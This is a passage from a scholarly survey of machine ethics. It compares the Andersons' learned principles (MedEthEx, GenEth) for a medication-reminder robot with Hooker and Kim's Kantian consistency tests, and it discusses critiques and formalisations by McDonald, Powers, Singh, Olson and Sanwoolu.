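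Hooker and Kim accept that notifying could violate his autonomy if it took away privileges he planned to use. The case description includes no such penalty, so in their view notifying does not violate his autonomy, and both options should score 0 for autonomy.

Hooker and Kim also looked for a justification of the score in Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others*, which the Andersons had relied on. They found none in the book beyond its authors' expert opinion.

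Part of the criticism applies only to Hooker and Kim's own numbers, which they introduce with the word "suppose". Autonomy scores run from -1 to +1 in the reminder system that Anderson and Anderson describe, and MedEthEx has no -2 for autonomy either. But a score of -1 would still count the email as a violation, so the smaller number doesn't answer the objection.

### Wishes and actions

The Andersons could reply that the score follows from their definitions and requires no intuition. On MedEthEx's scale, Anderson and colleagues give -1 to a health worker who doesn't immediately go along with the patient's wishes. Notifying the overseer also goes against the patient's wishes, so it gets a negative score too.

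Hooker and Kim reply that notifying may go against the patient's wishes "in some colloquial sense", but that this doesn't make it a violation of autonomy. A definition can't show that going against a wish matters morally, or that it matters more than the patient's comfort. The Andersons need a separate reason for that, and in this case they seem to have only the verdict.

The GenEth dialogue about the same kind of refusal supports this suspicion, because the ethicist entered respect for autonomy only when the program prompted for something to explain the verdict. A feature added to explain a verdict can't also be evidence that the verdict is right, though looking for such a feature is reasonable if the verdict is already secure.

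Hooker and Kim's definition has its own problems. A doctor who tries again to persuade a patient doesn't interfere with the patient's actions either, since the patient can refuse the second time as easily as the first. If only interference counts, trying again should score 0 for autonomy in MedEthEx too. The doctor in the antibiotic case would then have two strong reasons to try again and no reason not to. That would remove almost all of the dilemma MedEthEx was supposed to resolve, though some people would welcome the result.

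The definition also seems too narrow to cover disclosures of private information. Suppose the robot emailed the patient's employer instead of his nurse. Unless this interfered with his plans, it would not violate his autonomy in Hooker and Kim's sense, but most people would say the robot had wronged him. Hooker and Kim could condemn the email under their theory's other principles, but in the medication case they assume that notifying the nurse breaks none of these, because they want to concentrate on autonomy.

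Hooker and Kim are right that the Andersons' score needed a better defence. Telling a nurse who is already responsible for the patient is very different from telling his employer, and it is hard to see why it should count against his autonomy as heavily as Hooker and Kim's version of the scores implies. But the score of 0 follows only from their definition of autonomy, and an ethicist who thinks patients should have some control over who knows what about them has a reason to reject it.

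### What depends on the score

MedEthEx's clauses show how much difference the autonomy scores make, but only as an illustration, because MedEthEx learned them from a dilemma about persuading patients. The Andersons at first used its principle for reminders too, but GenEth later learned a separate principle for reminders.

With the original scores, the differentials for not notifying over notifying are 0 for nonmaleficence, -2 for beneficence and +4 for autonomy. These satisfy the antibiotic clause, which requires at least +3 on autonomy. The differentials for notifying over not notifying are 0, +2 and -4, which satisfy no clause, because none allows a differential below -2 on autonomy. So the advice is not to notify.

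If autonomy scores 0 for both options, the differentials for notifying become 0, +2 and 0. The rumour clause requires at least -1, -3 and -1, so notifying ranks above not notifying. But the differentials for not notifying are now 0, -2 and 0, which satisfy the same clause, so not notifying also ranks above notifying.

This result is odd, because notifying would do the patient some good and there is no reason against it, so it should be chosen. MedEthEx's makers did not have to prevent this problem, because their scale has no 0 for autonomy.

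The principle that GenEth learned for reminders has the same weakness. As Anderson and Anderson set it out, one option is preferable to the other if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is at least 1 point better for preventing harm.
- It is at least 3 points better for benefit.
- It is no more than 1 point worse for preventing harm, 3 points worse for benefit and 1 point worse for autonomy.

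If notifying scores -1 on autonomy and not notifying scores +1, not notifying meets only the last condition, and notifying meets none. If autonomy is scored 0, both options meet the last condition. The table compares these results with what a program would recommend if it just added up the scores.

| Autonomy scores (notify, don't notify) | Adding up the scores | MedEthEx's clauses | Reminder system's principle |
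|---|---|---|---|
| -2, +2 | Don't notify | Don't notify | Outside its range |
| -1, +1 | Tie | Don't notify | Don't notify |
| 0, 0 | Notify | Each ranks above the other | Each ranks above the other |

Hooker and Kim's correction would remove the Andersons' answer but would not produce the opposite one. It would leave the actions equally preferable, and Anderson and Anderson say that the robot can then choose any of them. The robot might therefore report one refusal to the overseer and not the next, even if the two were exactly alike.

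An ethicist who accepted the new scores could fix this by adding one training case in which autonomy is 0 for both options and notifying is right. It would be enough for MedEthEx to raise the rumour clause's autonomy minimum from -1 to +1 and add a clause requiring at least +1 on beneficence and at least -1 on autonomy. These changes would leave all 18 original answers the same. The learning method can therefore accommodate Hooker and Kim's objection, but the ethicist still has to decide whether they are right about the score.

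### Ten thousand shareholders

Hooker and Kim's other objection about autonomy concerns the number of people who benefit. In the medication case, the patient whose autonomy is at stake is also the only person who could benefit. Hooker and Kim imagine a company whose manager is unjustly accused of fraud. The company could send her to prison, satisfy the media and boost its share price by testifying falsely against her.

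If ten thousand other people each gain 1 point, the total benefit is 10,000. Hooker and Kim say that the Andersons' system would then need an autonomy score of -10,001 to avoid recommending the false testimony. With only one shareholder, -2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend so heavily on how many people would profit from violating it.

This objection assumes that the system adds up its scores. JEREMY does, and the objection works well against it. But the Andersons' later programs learn clauses that set thresholds, so MedEthEx can accept the refusal in the antibiotic case even though the scores add up in favour of trying again. Hooker and Kim's version of the medication case doesn't show this difference, because adding up their scores happens to give the same answer as the clauses.

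Under MedEthEx's clauses, the number of shareholders need not matter. Suppose that testifying falsely scores -2 for autonomy and refusing to testify scores +2. Refusing then has a differential of +4 for autonomy, which satisfies the antibiotic clause however much the shareholders would gain. Testifying is 4 points behind on autonomy, so it satisfies no clause. Widening the scale for benefit need not change this. Anderson and Anderson explain that GenEth starts each search with the lowest minimums the current scales allow, so a clause can still leave benefit unrestricted after the scale has grown.

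The argument has a gap even if the system adds up its scores. The manager's autonomy would not need a different score for each number of shareholders, because a constant -10,001 would protect her from one as well as from ten thousand. The real problem with adding is that enough shareholders could outweigh any fixed score. Ross's duties of non-maleficence, fidelity and justice would also count against the testimony, because prison would harm the manager and the testimony would be both a lie and an injustice.

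Still, thresholds don't guarantee the manager's safety. Under the reminder system's principle, an advantage of 3 points on benefit is enough, whatever the effect on autonomy. If the shareholders' gain were that large, testifying falsely would rank above refusing. Refusing would also rank above testifying falsely, because it prevents harm to the manager, so the system could choose either. Nobody designed this principle for courtrooms, and the Andersons would want new training cases before using it in one. But the example shows that the manager's protection would depend on which cases the ethicists supplied. Hooker and Kim want a theory of autonomy that rules out the false testimony in principle, and the Andersons don't have one.

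Thresholds can also give too little weight to the number of people affected. In MedEthEx, that number is only one factor in a score capped at 2. Suppose a patient with a dangerous infectious disease makes a fully autonomous decision to refuse treatment, and the harm score includes the danger to other people. The antibiotic clause would protect his refusal whether he was likely to infect two people or ten thousand. An ethicist could add cases to change this, but she would have to decide how many infections outweigh a refusal.

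### Is an intuition an argument?

Hooker and Kim object more generally that intuition "is not itself an argument", a point they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They grant that intuition may be an important part of ethical reasoning and mention Rawls's reflective equilibrium as an example.

The Andersons can build their reply on that concession, since they claim to follow Rawls. Anderson and colleagues think the plausible principle MedEthEx produced "gives credence" to Rawls's method. An intuition can also be evidence without being an argument, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Every argument needs premises, and they can't all be conclusions of earlier arguments.

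This is a good defence of using intuitions, but it supports the learned principle better than the ethicists' verdicts. If a nurse asks why the robot didn't notify her, the Andersons can show her the clause it used and the training cases behind it, but the program can't explain why the ethicists were right about those cases. Asking a second ethicist may not be an independent check, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

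Hooker and Kim also say that morally irrelevant cues affect people's intuitions. They expect the Andersons to reply that they use professional ethicists. Hooker and Kim answer that professionals' intuitions are not significantly different from anyone else's, citing a 2016 review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust.

In a footnote, however, Hooker and Kim concede that the review covers research on whether ethicists behave consistently with their ethical beliefs, not on their intuitions. They suggest that if people often use intuitions to guide their behaviour, the review implies that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's.

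That inference is weak, because if ethicists often fail to do what they believe is right, their behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of their beliefs. A doctor who smokes, for example, can still be an excellent judge of the dangers of smoking.

Hooker and Kim had better evidence available, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments had already tested ethicists' judgements directly. The Andersons could best reply that their training cases are much clearer than those in the experiments. But an ethicist who is sure that the robot should leave the patient alone may still be unsure how badly an email would violate the patient's autonomy.

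### Copying human mistakes

Hooker and Kim think that relying on intuition conflicts with a major reason for building ethical machines. One of the main reasons for developing driverless cars, for example, is that human error is a leading cause of accidents. If human moral intuitions are unreliable too, they argue, machine ethics should avoid them.

The Andersons agree that machines should not copy people. In the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson criticises AI researchers for trying to reproduce human intelligence and even human values. "We are not ideal beings!" she says, and she thinks machines can do better.

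They can do so even with a rule that came from human judgement. Susan Leigh Anderson says that human drivers are often distracted, tired or impaired. A driver who falls asleep hasn't misjudged whether pedestrians matter, and engineers can use human judgement about what a car should avoid without giving the car human lapses. Similarly, a robot can apply a rule that an ethicist derived from a medication case without getting tired or taking a dislike to the patient. Michael Anderson says that machine ethics offers "consistent, impartial treatment of like cases".

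But consistency is a disadvantage when the rule is wrong. If the autonomy score in the medication case is mistaken, every robot with that principle will repeat the mistake with every patient, whereas human carers wouldn't all make the same mistake. The objection therefore applies to mistakes in the ethicists' considered judgements, but barely to ordinary lapses.

Hooker and Kim concede that their theory also needs people to identify the action plans it assesses, and a programmer to apply its principles using factual knowledge and a view of what it is rational to believe. They say this calls on human judgement "only in matters of fact". But a programmer who misunderstood the facts could still give the machine a bad rule.

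Olson (2026) makes two related complaints about machines that follow human moral intuitions as fixed rules about actions, such as a rule against doing harm. Olson argues that these rules leave out the agent's purpose in acting, and that they depend on people being able to list their moral intuitions.

GenEth largely avoids the problem of listing intuitions in advance, because the program prompts the ethicist for new features as cases require them. The objection about purposes is harder to answer. Anderson and Anderson describe an action entirely by how far each ethically relevant feature is present in it. Notifying a nurse so that she can help a patient and notifying her so that she can punish the patient would therefore get the same scores, unless an ethicist added a feature to distinguish them. This matters less for a reminder robot, whose designers have already fixed its purpose, than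 for a machine that does many kinds of work.

### When ethicists disagree

Hooker and Kim say the Andersons' system is "helpless" when ethicists have no consensus. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions in those cases. They add that if ethicists can't reach a consensus about a whole area of work, it would be unwise to let autonomous machines operate in it.

Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid the decision, because not choosing is also a choice. They also point out that the Andersons themselves hope machine ethics will produce breakthroughs in dilemmas that human ethicists can't resolve, which a program won't do if it avoids those dilemmas.

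The software can still give an answer in a disputed case, so "helpless" is too strong. Once someone has scored the options, the learned clauses apply just as they do in an agreed case. A principle that fits all the agreed cases might also help to settle a disputed one, and Rawls made this one of his tests for a good principle. But nobody could check the answer against a consensus, and under the Andersons' policy a machine may not act on it.

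The Andersons' best reply to the claim that not choosing is a choice is that people can make the decision earlier, by not giving the machine the job, so that it never has to decide whether to notify anyone. This reply works well for new uses of machines, but less well if the alternative is a simple alarm that either always or never reports a missed dose. Either alarm would apply one side's answer to every patient, regardless of how much good the medicine would do.

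Michael Anderson also suggests that a machine that has run out of time can choose either option if the competing duties are very closely tied. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once told Susan Leigh Anderson, "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." Choosing either option is sensible if both are about equally good. But ethicists can also be divided because half of them are badly wrong, and then an arbitrary choice has a good chance of being a serious mistake.

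An adviser such as MedEthEx can leave a disputed decision to its user. The reminder robot can't do this so easily, because it passes a decision to a human by notifying the overseer. If ethicists disagreed about whether the robot should report a refused dose, referring the question to the overseer would reveal the refusal, and the patient would lose the privacy in dispute.

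## 2018 to 2026: deriving ethical rules from consistency instead

Hooker and Kim would test whether the reasons behind a machine's rule are consistent, instead of relying on ethicists' verdicts. They start from Kant's idea that anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must accept that the same reasons justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. They call this the universality of reason and derive three principles from it. On this view, an action is wrong if the agent's reasons for it are incoherent, whatever ethicists feel about it.

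Hooker and Kim don't think current machines have obligations of their own, so they treat the programmer as the agent and ask which rules a programmer could consistently put into a machine.

### Action plans

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, distinguish actions from mere behaviour by whether the agent has reasons. Their example of mere behaviour is a hiccup, which has causes but no reasons. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both, so it is an action.

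An action plan has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which suits programmers because they write instructions the same way. The list of reasons must be complete enough that the agent acts whenever all of them apply, and it must leave out anything the agent would ignore.

The plan must also be as general as the agent's actual thinking. Suppose an ambulance driver is late for a meeting with his boss and uses the siren to get through heavy traffic, although there is no emergency. He might say that his reasons are the meeting, the traffic and the fact that he can get away with it. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children from day care, his reason isn't specific to the meeting. His real plan is to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time, he would otherwise be late, and he can get away with it.

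Without this requirement, people could pass a consistency test just by adding details. Ambulance drivers are rarely late to see their bosses in heavy traffic, so they could all misuse the siren on those occasions and still get away with it. If they misused it whenever they were in a hurry, the city would crack down.

### The three principles

Under the generalization principle, an agent must be able to rationally believe that their reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons did the same thing. Lying whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. The principle allows some lies. Hooker and Kim's example is the office workers who told the police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. They lied to avoid giving the family away, and the lie would still serve that purpose if everyone in their position lied and the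 police believed none of them.

The joint autonomy principle forbids a plan that the agent is rationally constrained to believe will interfere with other people's ethical plans. The principle is called "joint" because it covers cases such as throwing a bomb into a crowd, which is bound to wreck somebody's plans, though it isn't certain whose. Hooker and Kim argue that anyone who violates another person's autonomy must accept that the other person could have the same reasons to violate theirs, and is therefore endorsing the defeat of their own plans. They consider this a contradiction.

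The utilitarian principle applies only to actions that pass the other two tests. The agent must choose one of these that they can rationally believe produces at least as much utility as any other. Utility is whatever the agent regards as an end in itself, such as happiness. This order protects the manager in the fraud example. Prison would interfere with her plans, so false testimony is ruled out before anyone counts the shareholders' gains.

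Kim and colleagues and Hooker and Kim write the principles in modal logic, which adds symbols for possibility and necessity to ordinary logic. Here the symbols concern what it is rational to believe:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(a), A(a) | The reasons apply to agent a; a does the action |
| C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a) | Agent a takes those reasons to justify the action |
| ∧, ∨, ¬, → | And, or, not, implies |
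| ∀x, ∀B | For every agent x; for every action B |
| P(S) | S is physically possible |
| □ₐS | Rationality requires a to believe S |
| ◇ₐS | Agent a can rationally believe S |
| A(a) ↪ ¬B(b) | a's doing A interferes with b's doing B |
| u(C(a), A(a)) | Total net expected utility of the action in those circumstances |
| E(C(a), B(a)) | B is available to a in those circumstances and passes the first two tests |

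A plan passes the generalization test if:

◇ₐP( ∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

In words, a can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while a's reasons still apply and a acts on them.

A plan violates the joint autonomy of agents b₁ to bₙ, who plan to do B₁ to Bₙ for reasons D₁ to Dₙ, if:

□ₐP( C(a) ∧ D₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Dₙ(bₙ) ) ∧ □ₐ( A(a) ↪ ¬(B₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Bₙ(bₙ)) )

For an action to be a violation, agent a must believe both that everyone's reasons could apply at the same time and that the action would stop the others from all carrying out their plans.

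A plan passes the utilitarian test if:

◇ₐ∀B( E(C(a), B(a)) → u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), B(a)) )

### Stealing a watch

Suppose a shop displays watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras. Let C₁(a) mean that a wants an item on display, C₂(a) that a can get away with stealing it, and A₁(a) that a steals it. The generalization test becomes:

◇ₐP( ∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) )

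The thief would have to believe that everyone could steal whenever they wanted something and could get away with it, and that the thief could still get away with stealing. But in that case the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system. C₂(a) would then be false, so the plan fails.

The theft correctly fails the generalization test, but only because it would stop working if everyone did it. Most people think it is wrong because the watch belongs to someone else. If shops had no way to protect themselves, the same plan might pass the test, though it could still violate the other two principles.

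### The medication case, with and without consent

In the original case, notifying the overseer doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. Hooker and Kim also assume that notifying produces more utility, because the medicine would make the patient more comfortable. Their principles therefore favour notifying.

To show what consent does, they change the case so that the patient loses some privileges he plans to use if he refuses. In the concrete version in their 2019 article, a nursing-home patient needs a medicine to avoid becoming disoriented, and the staff keep disoriented patients indoors because the streets outside are busy. She may have a coherent reason to go out anyway.

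Let K mean that the patient has given informed consent to notification, M that she took the medicine on time, and W that she wants to use her privileges. Hooker and Kim consider two plans she might have:

- M ∧ W ⇒ use the privileges
- ¬K ∧ ¬M ∧ W ⇒ use the privileges

The robot violates her autonomy only if its reasons and hers could apply together, since notifying would certainly get in her way.

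| Robot's policy | Patient who plans to go out after taking the medicine | Patient who plans to go out after refusing it without having consented |
|---|---|---|
| Notify after any refusal (¬M) | No clash: she can't both take and refuse the medicine | Clash: all the reasons can apply together |
| Notify after a refusal if she consented (K ∧ ¬M) | No clash: she can't both take and refuse the medicine | No clash: she can't both have consented and not have consented |

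So notifying without consent is unethical if any patient plans to go out after refusing, and notifying with consent is acceptable.

The table leaves out a patient who consented, refused the medicine and plans to go out anyway. Her plan would clash with the robot's policy, but Hooker and Kim say the plan isn't rational, because a rational plan must take her consent into account. That is reasonable if she consented this morning. But if she signed a form two years ago and has since changed her mind, the logic doesn't determine whether K is still true, so somebody has to decide.

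Hooker and Kim set conditions on consent. The staff should discuss the consequences with the patient, not just hand her papers to sign, and she must have realistic alternatives. But whether a frail person with nowhere else to live has a realistic alternative is partly a moral question.

### Turning principles into questions of fact

In 2021, Kim and colleagues used the principles in a new way, partly to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". They apply a principle to a particular plan to get a test proposition, which must be true if the plan is ethical. Ethics determines which proposition to test, and observation shows whether it is true. The formula for stealing a watch is one such proposition.

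For autonomy, they ask whether a's plan is consistent with another agent's plan, C′(b) ⇒ᵦ A′(b):

◇ₐP(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

An agent's action plan is consistent with another person's if the agent can rationally believe either that both actions could happen together or that the reasons for them could never apply together. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road without seeing a car, and a bystander pulls him back. He can't both cross and be pulled back, but he planned to cross only if no car was coming, and the bystander acted because one was. Their reasons can't apply together, so the bystander has not violated the pedestrian's autonomy.

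| Plan | Factual question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steal from a shop whenever one can get away with it | Could a thief still get away with it if everyone did this? | No, if shop owners say they would tighten security |
| Use an ambulance siren whenever it saves time | Would sirens still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip? | No, if other drivers would start to ignore them |
| Pull into traffic without waiting for a gap | Would waiting produce more utility? | Yes where drivers don't expect the move, but perhaps not where they make room for it |

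Public opinion has a limited role in the traffic example. What local drivers consider acceptable affects how they will react, and therefore how dangerous the move is, but doesn't by itself determine whether the move is right.

This is the most useful part of the proposal. Researchers can ask drivers how they would respond to constant sirens, but they have no similar way to find out whether an email scores -1 or -2 for autonomy. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody can observe a world where every ambulance misuses its siren, and people are often wrong about how they would behave.

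The method also requires the part of the machine that makes ethically relevant decisions to consist of rules, because only rules state reasons. A designer could write the rule "if the neural network recommends the siren, use it", but would then have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed that network. Hooker and Kim acknowledge that this could be difficult, because it is hard to see how the network makes its decisions.

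Kim and colleagues don't present a working system. Hooker and Kim suggested, as a next step, an "ethical blocks world", a simple artificial world in which every agent has a precisely defined plan and ethics becomes a matter of computation.

### Has intuition gone?

Hooker and Kim concede that people must still identify the action plans and supply the facts. They say none of this needs moral intuition, though some of it seems to.

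One problem is that they leave interference undefined because they think it is clear enough for practical purposes. They say it works in one direction. If you pull me off the street, you interfere with my crossing, but my crossing doesn't interfere with your pulling. The only reason they give is that "we do not wish to say" otherwise. Most people would agree, but that is an appeal to intuition. The 2021 formula drops the one-way symbol and tests only whether both actions could happen, so it treats the pedestrian and the person grabbing him alike unless one of them violates another principle.

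McDonald's *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022) gives a more ordinary example. Two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, and one takes it first. He has defeated the other guest's plan but done nothing wrong. Hooker and Kim could reply that she planned to take the brie only *if it was still there*, so nobody interfered with her plan. This is a good reply, but it depends on knowing how people normally share food at parties. A guest who planned to have the last slice no matter who reached it first would still have a complaint under the formula.

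How general a plan is can be harder to determine for a machine than for a person. Whether the ambulance driver would also use the siren to collect his children is a fact about him, even if it is hard to discover. A machine's code doesn't settle the question in the same way. Hooker and Kim imagine a designer who writes a separate siren rule for every combination of two locations and a time of day. Each rule would pass the generalization test because it would rarely apply. They say the designer's real reason is to transport patients faster, so that is the plan to test. This is sensible, but it relies on the designer being honest about the rules' purpose.

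The test also gives an odd result when someone's reasons really are narrow. A driver who would misuse the siren only to see his boss passes, while a driver with the more ordinary attitude, who would misuse it for other appointments too, fails.

Who gets hurt can depend on what it is rational to believe. Kim and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another driver follows closely behind. They say the first driver may brake because the car behind could stop in time, "even if this is improbable". In their view, the driver must not carry on, because it would be irrational to believe that the pedestrian could escape serious injury. But pedestrians do sometimes jump clear. If a small chance that the car behind will stop is enough to permit braking, it is hard to see why a small chance that the pedestrian will escape isn't enough to permit carrying on. The formula doesn't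 include probabilities, so somebody must decide which small chances count.

If the driver behind were certain to be seriously injured, both plans would fail the autonomy test, unless following too closely counts as accepting the risk. The utilitarian principle couldn't decide between them, because it compares only actions that pass the other tests. Hooker and Kim's own method would therefore not settle this case, although they called the Andersons' system helpless when ethicists disagree.

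The fourth problem is what has value in itself. McDonald complains that the proposal doesn't explain what utility is or how a machine would measure it. Kim and colleagues do define utility as whatever the agent is rationally committed to valuing as an end, but this doesn't determine whether the end is happiness, health or something else. They also mention that a rational agent might help the worst-off person as much as possible instead of maximising total utility, but they use the total because it is simpler and close enough for many purposes.

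These choices matter even in the original medication case. Once Hooker and Kim have decided that notifying respects autonomy, their conclusion depends entirely on their assumption that notifying produces more utility. The medicine would make the patient more comfortable, but he might be upset that the robot had reported him. Someone has to weigh these effects against each other, much as ethicists do when they score benefits for the Andersons.

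Hooker and Kim have removed ethicists' verdicts on whole cases, but moral judgement still affects how people describe and evaluate the cases. Removing those verdicts is a real improvement when the disputed question is factual, such as how drivers would respond to sirens, but it helps much less when the question is whether an old consent form still counts.

### Agreements that still seem wrong

McDonald also argues that the three principles permit things they should forbid. If someone plans to sell himself into slavery, the buyer doesn't interfere with his plans. McDonald gives two examples about self-driving cars:

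- **Lock**: buyers agree that the car will keep them locked inside unless they are about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people.
- **Veer**: everyone agrees that, when a crash is unavoidable, a car may steer into a pedestrian, or into a group smaller than the number of people in the car, to save those inside.

McDonald thinks both agreements could be universal, respect everyone's plans and maximise utility, but are still wrong because they use people merely as a means, which Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids. McDonald wants the formula to have more weight in machine ethics, but doubts that a machine could recognise what makes someone a person or when an action treats a person merely as a means.

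Hooker and Kim have a partial reply to Lock and to slavery, because their 2019 principle of informed consent requires the consent itself to be a coherent action plan, and perhaps nobody can coherently plan to give up the ability to make plans. But Hooker and Kim would need to show this, since people do sign away large parts of their freedom, as when they join an army.

Veer is less clearly wrong than McDonald suggests. If everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, the policy might make everyone safer. The main evidence against it is the intuition that it is wrong to run over a bystander who posed no threat. Hooker and Kim can accept Veer if intuitions don't count as evidence, but if they do, the Andersons were entitled to use them too.

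Without intuitions, the principles would rest on the universality of reason, which may not be enough to support them. A chess player can accept that her opponent has just as good a reason to try to win as she does, without deciding that he should win or contradicting herself by trying to stop him. Similarly, a thief could accept that other people's reasons for stealing are as good as his own without choosing a world in which everyone steals. Hooker and Kim need the stronger claim that every choice for oneself is a choice for all agents. Kim and colleagues say that defending their principles is beyond the scope of their paper and refer readers to other work.

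McDonald also objects that the generalization test misses some of Kant's own cases. Kant admitted that a world in which everyone ignores people in need is possible, but argued that nobody could rationally *will* it. The test checks only whether such a world is possible. This is a fair criticism of the generalization principle, but the utilitarian principle would often require people to help anyway. McDonald thinks it would require too much, since someone who told their car to drive to a shop for brie wouldn't want it to point out that they could be doing more good elsewhere.

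### What a consistency test can settle

Powers raised the worry that consistency alone is too weak before Hooker and Kim made their proposal. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Powers considered a machine that would sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency. A maxim is Kant's term for the principle a person acts on, similar to an action plan. Powers warned that the test might forbid only maxims that were obviously contradictory.

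The watch theft shows why. "I want it, I can get away with stealing it, so I will steal it" becomes contradictory only after someone adds that shops respond to theft. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, suggested supplying "buttressing" rules, but many such rules have exceptions, such as the rule that people generally keep their promises. A machine would then need non-monotonic reasoning, in which, unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can overturn a previously justified conclusion. Powers considered versions of Kant's test based on simple consistency, commonsense reasoning and belief revision.

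In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built a working version of the test in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. Singh added Kant's formula of universal law to an existing logic of obligation in about 100 lines of code. Under this formula, people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. Singh's program forbids a maxim that would no longer achieve its goal if everyone acted on it.

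The program proved that lying is wrong but joking is permissible. Singh had to supply definitions of both and the assumption that if everyone tells a particular lie, nobody will believe it. The lie then fails because it only works if someone believes it, whereas a joke still works without being believed. This is a neat result from very little information, although the definitions contain most of the argument.

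Formalising the rule also exposed a problem that Singh had not found in the philosophical literature. The rule became inconsistent when applied to maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", so Singh had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or goal.

Singh tested the program for eight properties that a Kantian system should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations. It passed all eight tests. The original logic without Kant's rule passed none, and a 1976 formalisation by the philosopher Moshe Kroy passed two. But Singh drew the tests from moral intuition as well as Kantian philosophy, and checked the program against them while developing it. Singh therefore relied partly on intuition to decide which version of the rule was good enough, though not in the proofs themselves.

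The program also needs someone to choose the maxim. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." This maxim passes because few people are called John Doe, so the lie would still work if all of them told it. In another example, a man wants to marry a man he loves. Critics say his maxim fails if it is "When I am a man, I will marry a man", because there would be no more children if all men did this. It passes if it is "When I love a man, I will marry him". Singh thinks the second maxim is the right one because people generally marry for love, and says programs will need a way to tell which circumstances are morally relevant.

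### Olson's logic

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a more detailed logic for the formula of universal law. A maxim has the form For(φ₁, φ₂), meaning "I will do φ₁ to achieve φ₂". Replacing the names in the maxim with variables turns it into a universal law. If Karli plans to get money for travel by falsely promising Jan that she will repay it, the universal law is that everyone who wants money to travel makes somebody a false promise.

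Karli's maxim is permissible only if she can will both the maxim and the universal law without contradiction. Under Olson's rules, a rational agent doesn't will both something and its opposite, wills whatever follows from what they will, and must be alive to will anything. An agent who acts for a purpose must also believe the action will help bring that purpose about.

Olson proves that three maxims are impermissible:

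| Maxim | Main background facts | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get money for travel | Someone else wants money for travel; people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones | The promise both does and doesn't get Karli the money |
| Murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely | Someone else wants the job; the murder works only if nobody murders Karli | The murder both does and doesn't secure the job |
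| Never help anyone, to have more leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without some help | Karli wills both that she is alive and that she isn't |

The third proof addresses McDonald's complaint about people who ignore others in need. The contradiction concerns something Karli needs in order to will anything, and Olson's logic distinguishes it from contradictions about whether an action would work. In Kant's terms, false promises and murder violate perfect duties, which always apply, while never helping violates an imperfect duty, which requires people to help sometimes.

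The proofs depend heavily on their background facts, though. The first assumes that a single false promise anywhere stops everyone from believing promises. That isn't true, since people make false promises every day and banks still lend money. The assumption also means that the proof barely needs Kant's idea of everyone acting the same way, because one other liar would be enough. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

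The murder proof depends on Karli wanting to keep the job *securely*. If she only wanted Jan dead, someone else could murder Karli afterwards without undoing what she had achieved. The proof would then need a different contradiction.

The logic also produces a strange duty to help. Olson concludes that Karli must help someone, but the formula keeps the purpose from the original maxim. Read literally, it requires her to help someone *in order to have leisure*, which Kant would not have considered a good reason to help.

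Olson proves all three results on paper and doesn't present a working program. The logic distinguishes actions by their purposes. Olson argues, without a formal proof, that a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life acts permissibly, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did the same.

Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to avoid the John Doe problem, but people can also change whether a maxim passes by redescribing the action. Karli can truthfully describe the murder as destroying "a collection of cells", and her maxim may then pass. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still requires moral intuition.

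### Can a language model choose the maxim?

Sanwoolu (2025) suggests that language models could choose the descriptions. This is a reply to philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy, who argue that Kant's test can't be used to decide which facts belong in a maxim. Causing pain is usually wrong, for example, but it may not be if the pain is a legal punishment, and it is wrong if the person punished was unjustly convicted. Someone has to identify these facts before testing the maxim. Kantians usually say that this takes practical judgement, and Sanwoolu argues that a language model could also do it, because it is sensitive to context.

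Sanwoolu tried this with Google's Gemini, using the example of Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first described Harry's maxim as using the oven even though it wastes energy, and classified it as failing Kant's test. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini suggested that Harry might be using the oven because he couldn't afford a better one, which it said might pass or fail. It also suggested that he might be using it just this once while working towards a more sustainable solution, which it rated as more likely to pass.

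The trial shows that a model can produce plausible maxims and identify relevant facts, such as Harry's lack of money. McDonald had doubted in 2022 that machines could reason this way. But Gemini's answers show how much the verdict depends on the description, and Sanwoolu gives no test for deciding which description is Harry's. Sanwoolu also proposes training models on examples of how a Kantian agent chooses and tests maxims. Someone would have to select those examples and decide which choices were good, as the Andersons' ethicists did for MedEthEx.

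## 2018 to 2025: does learning from ethicists derive an ought from an is?

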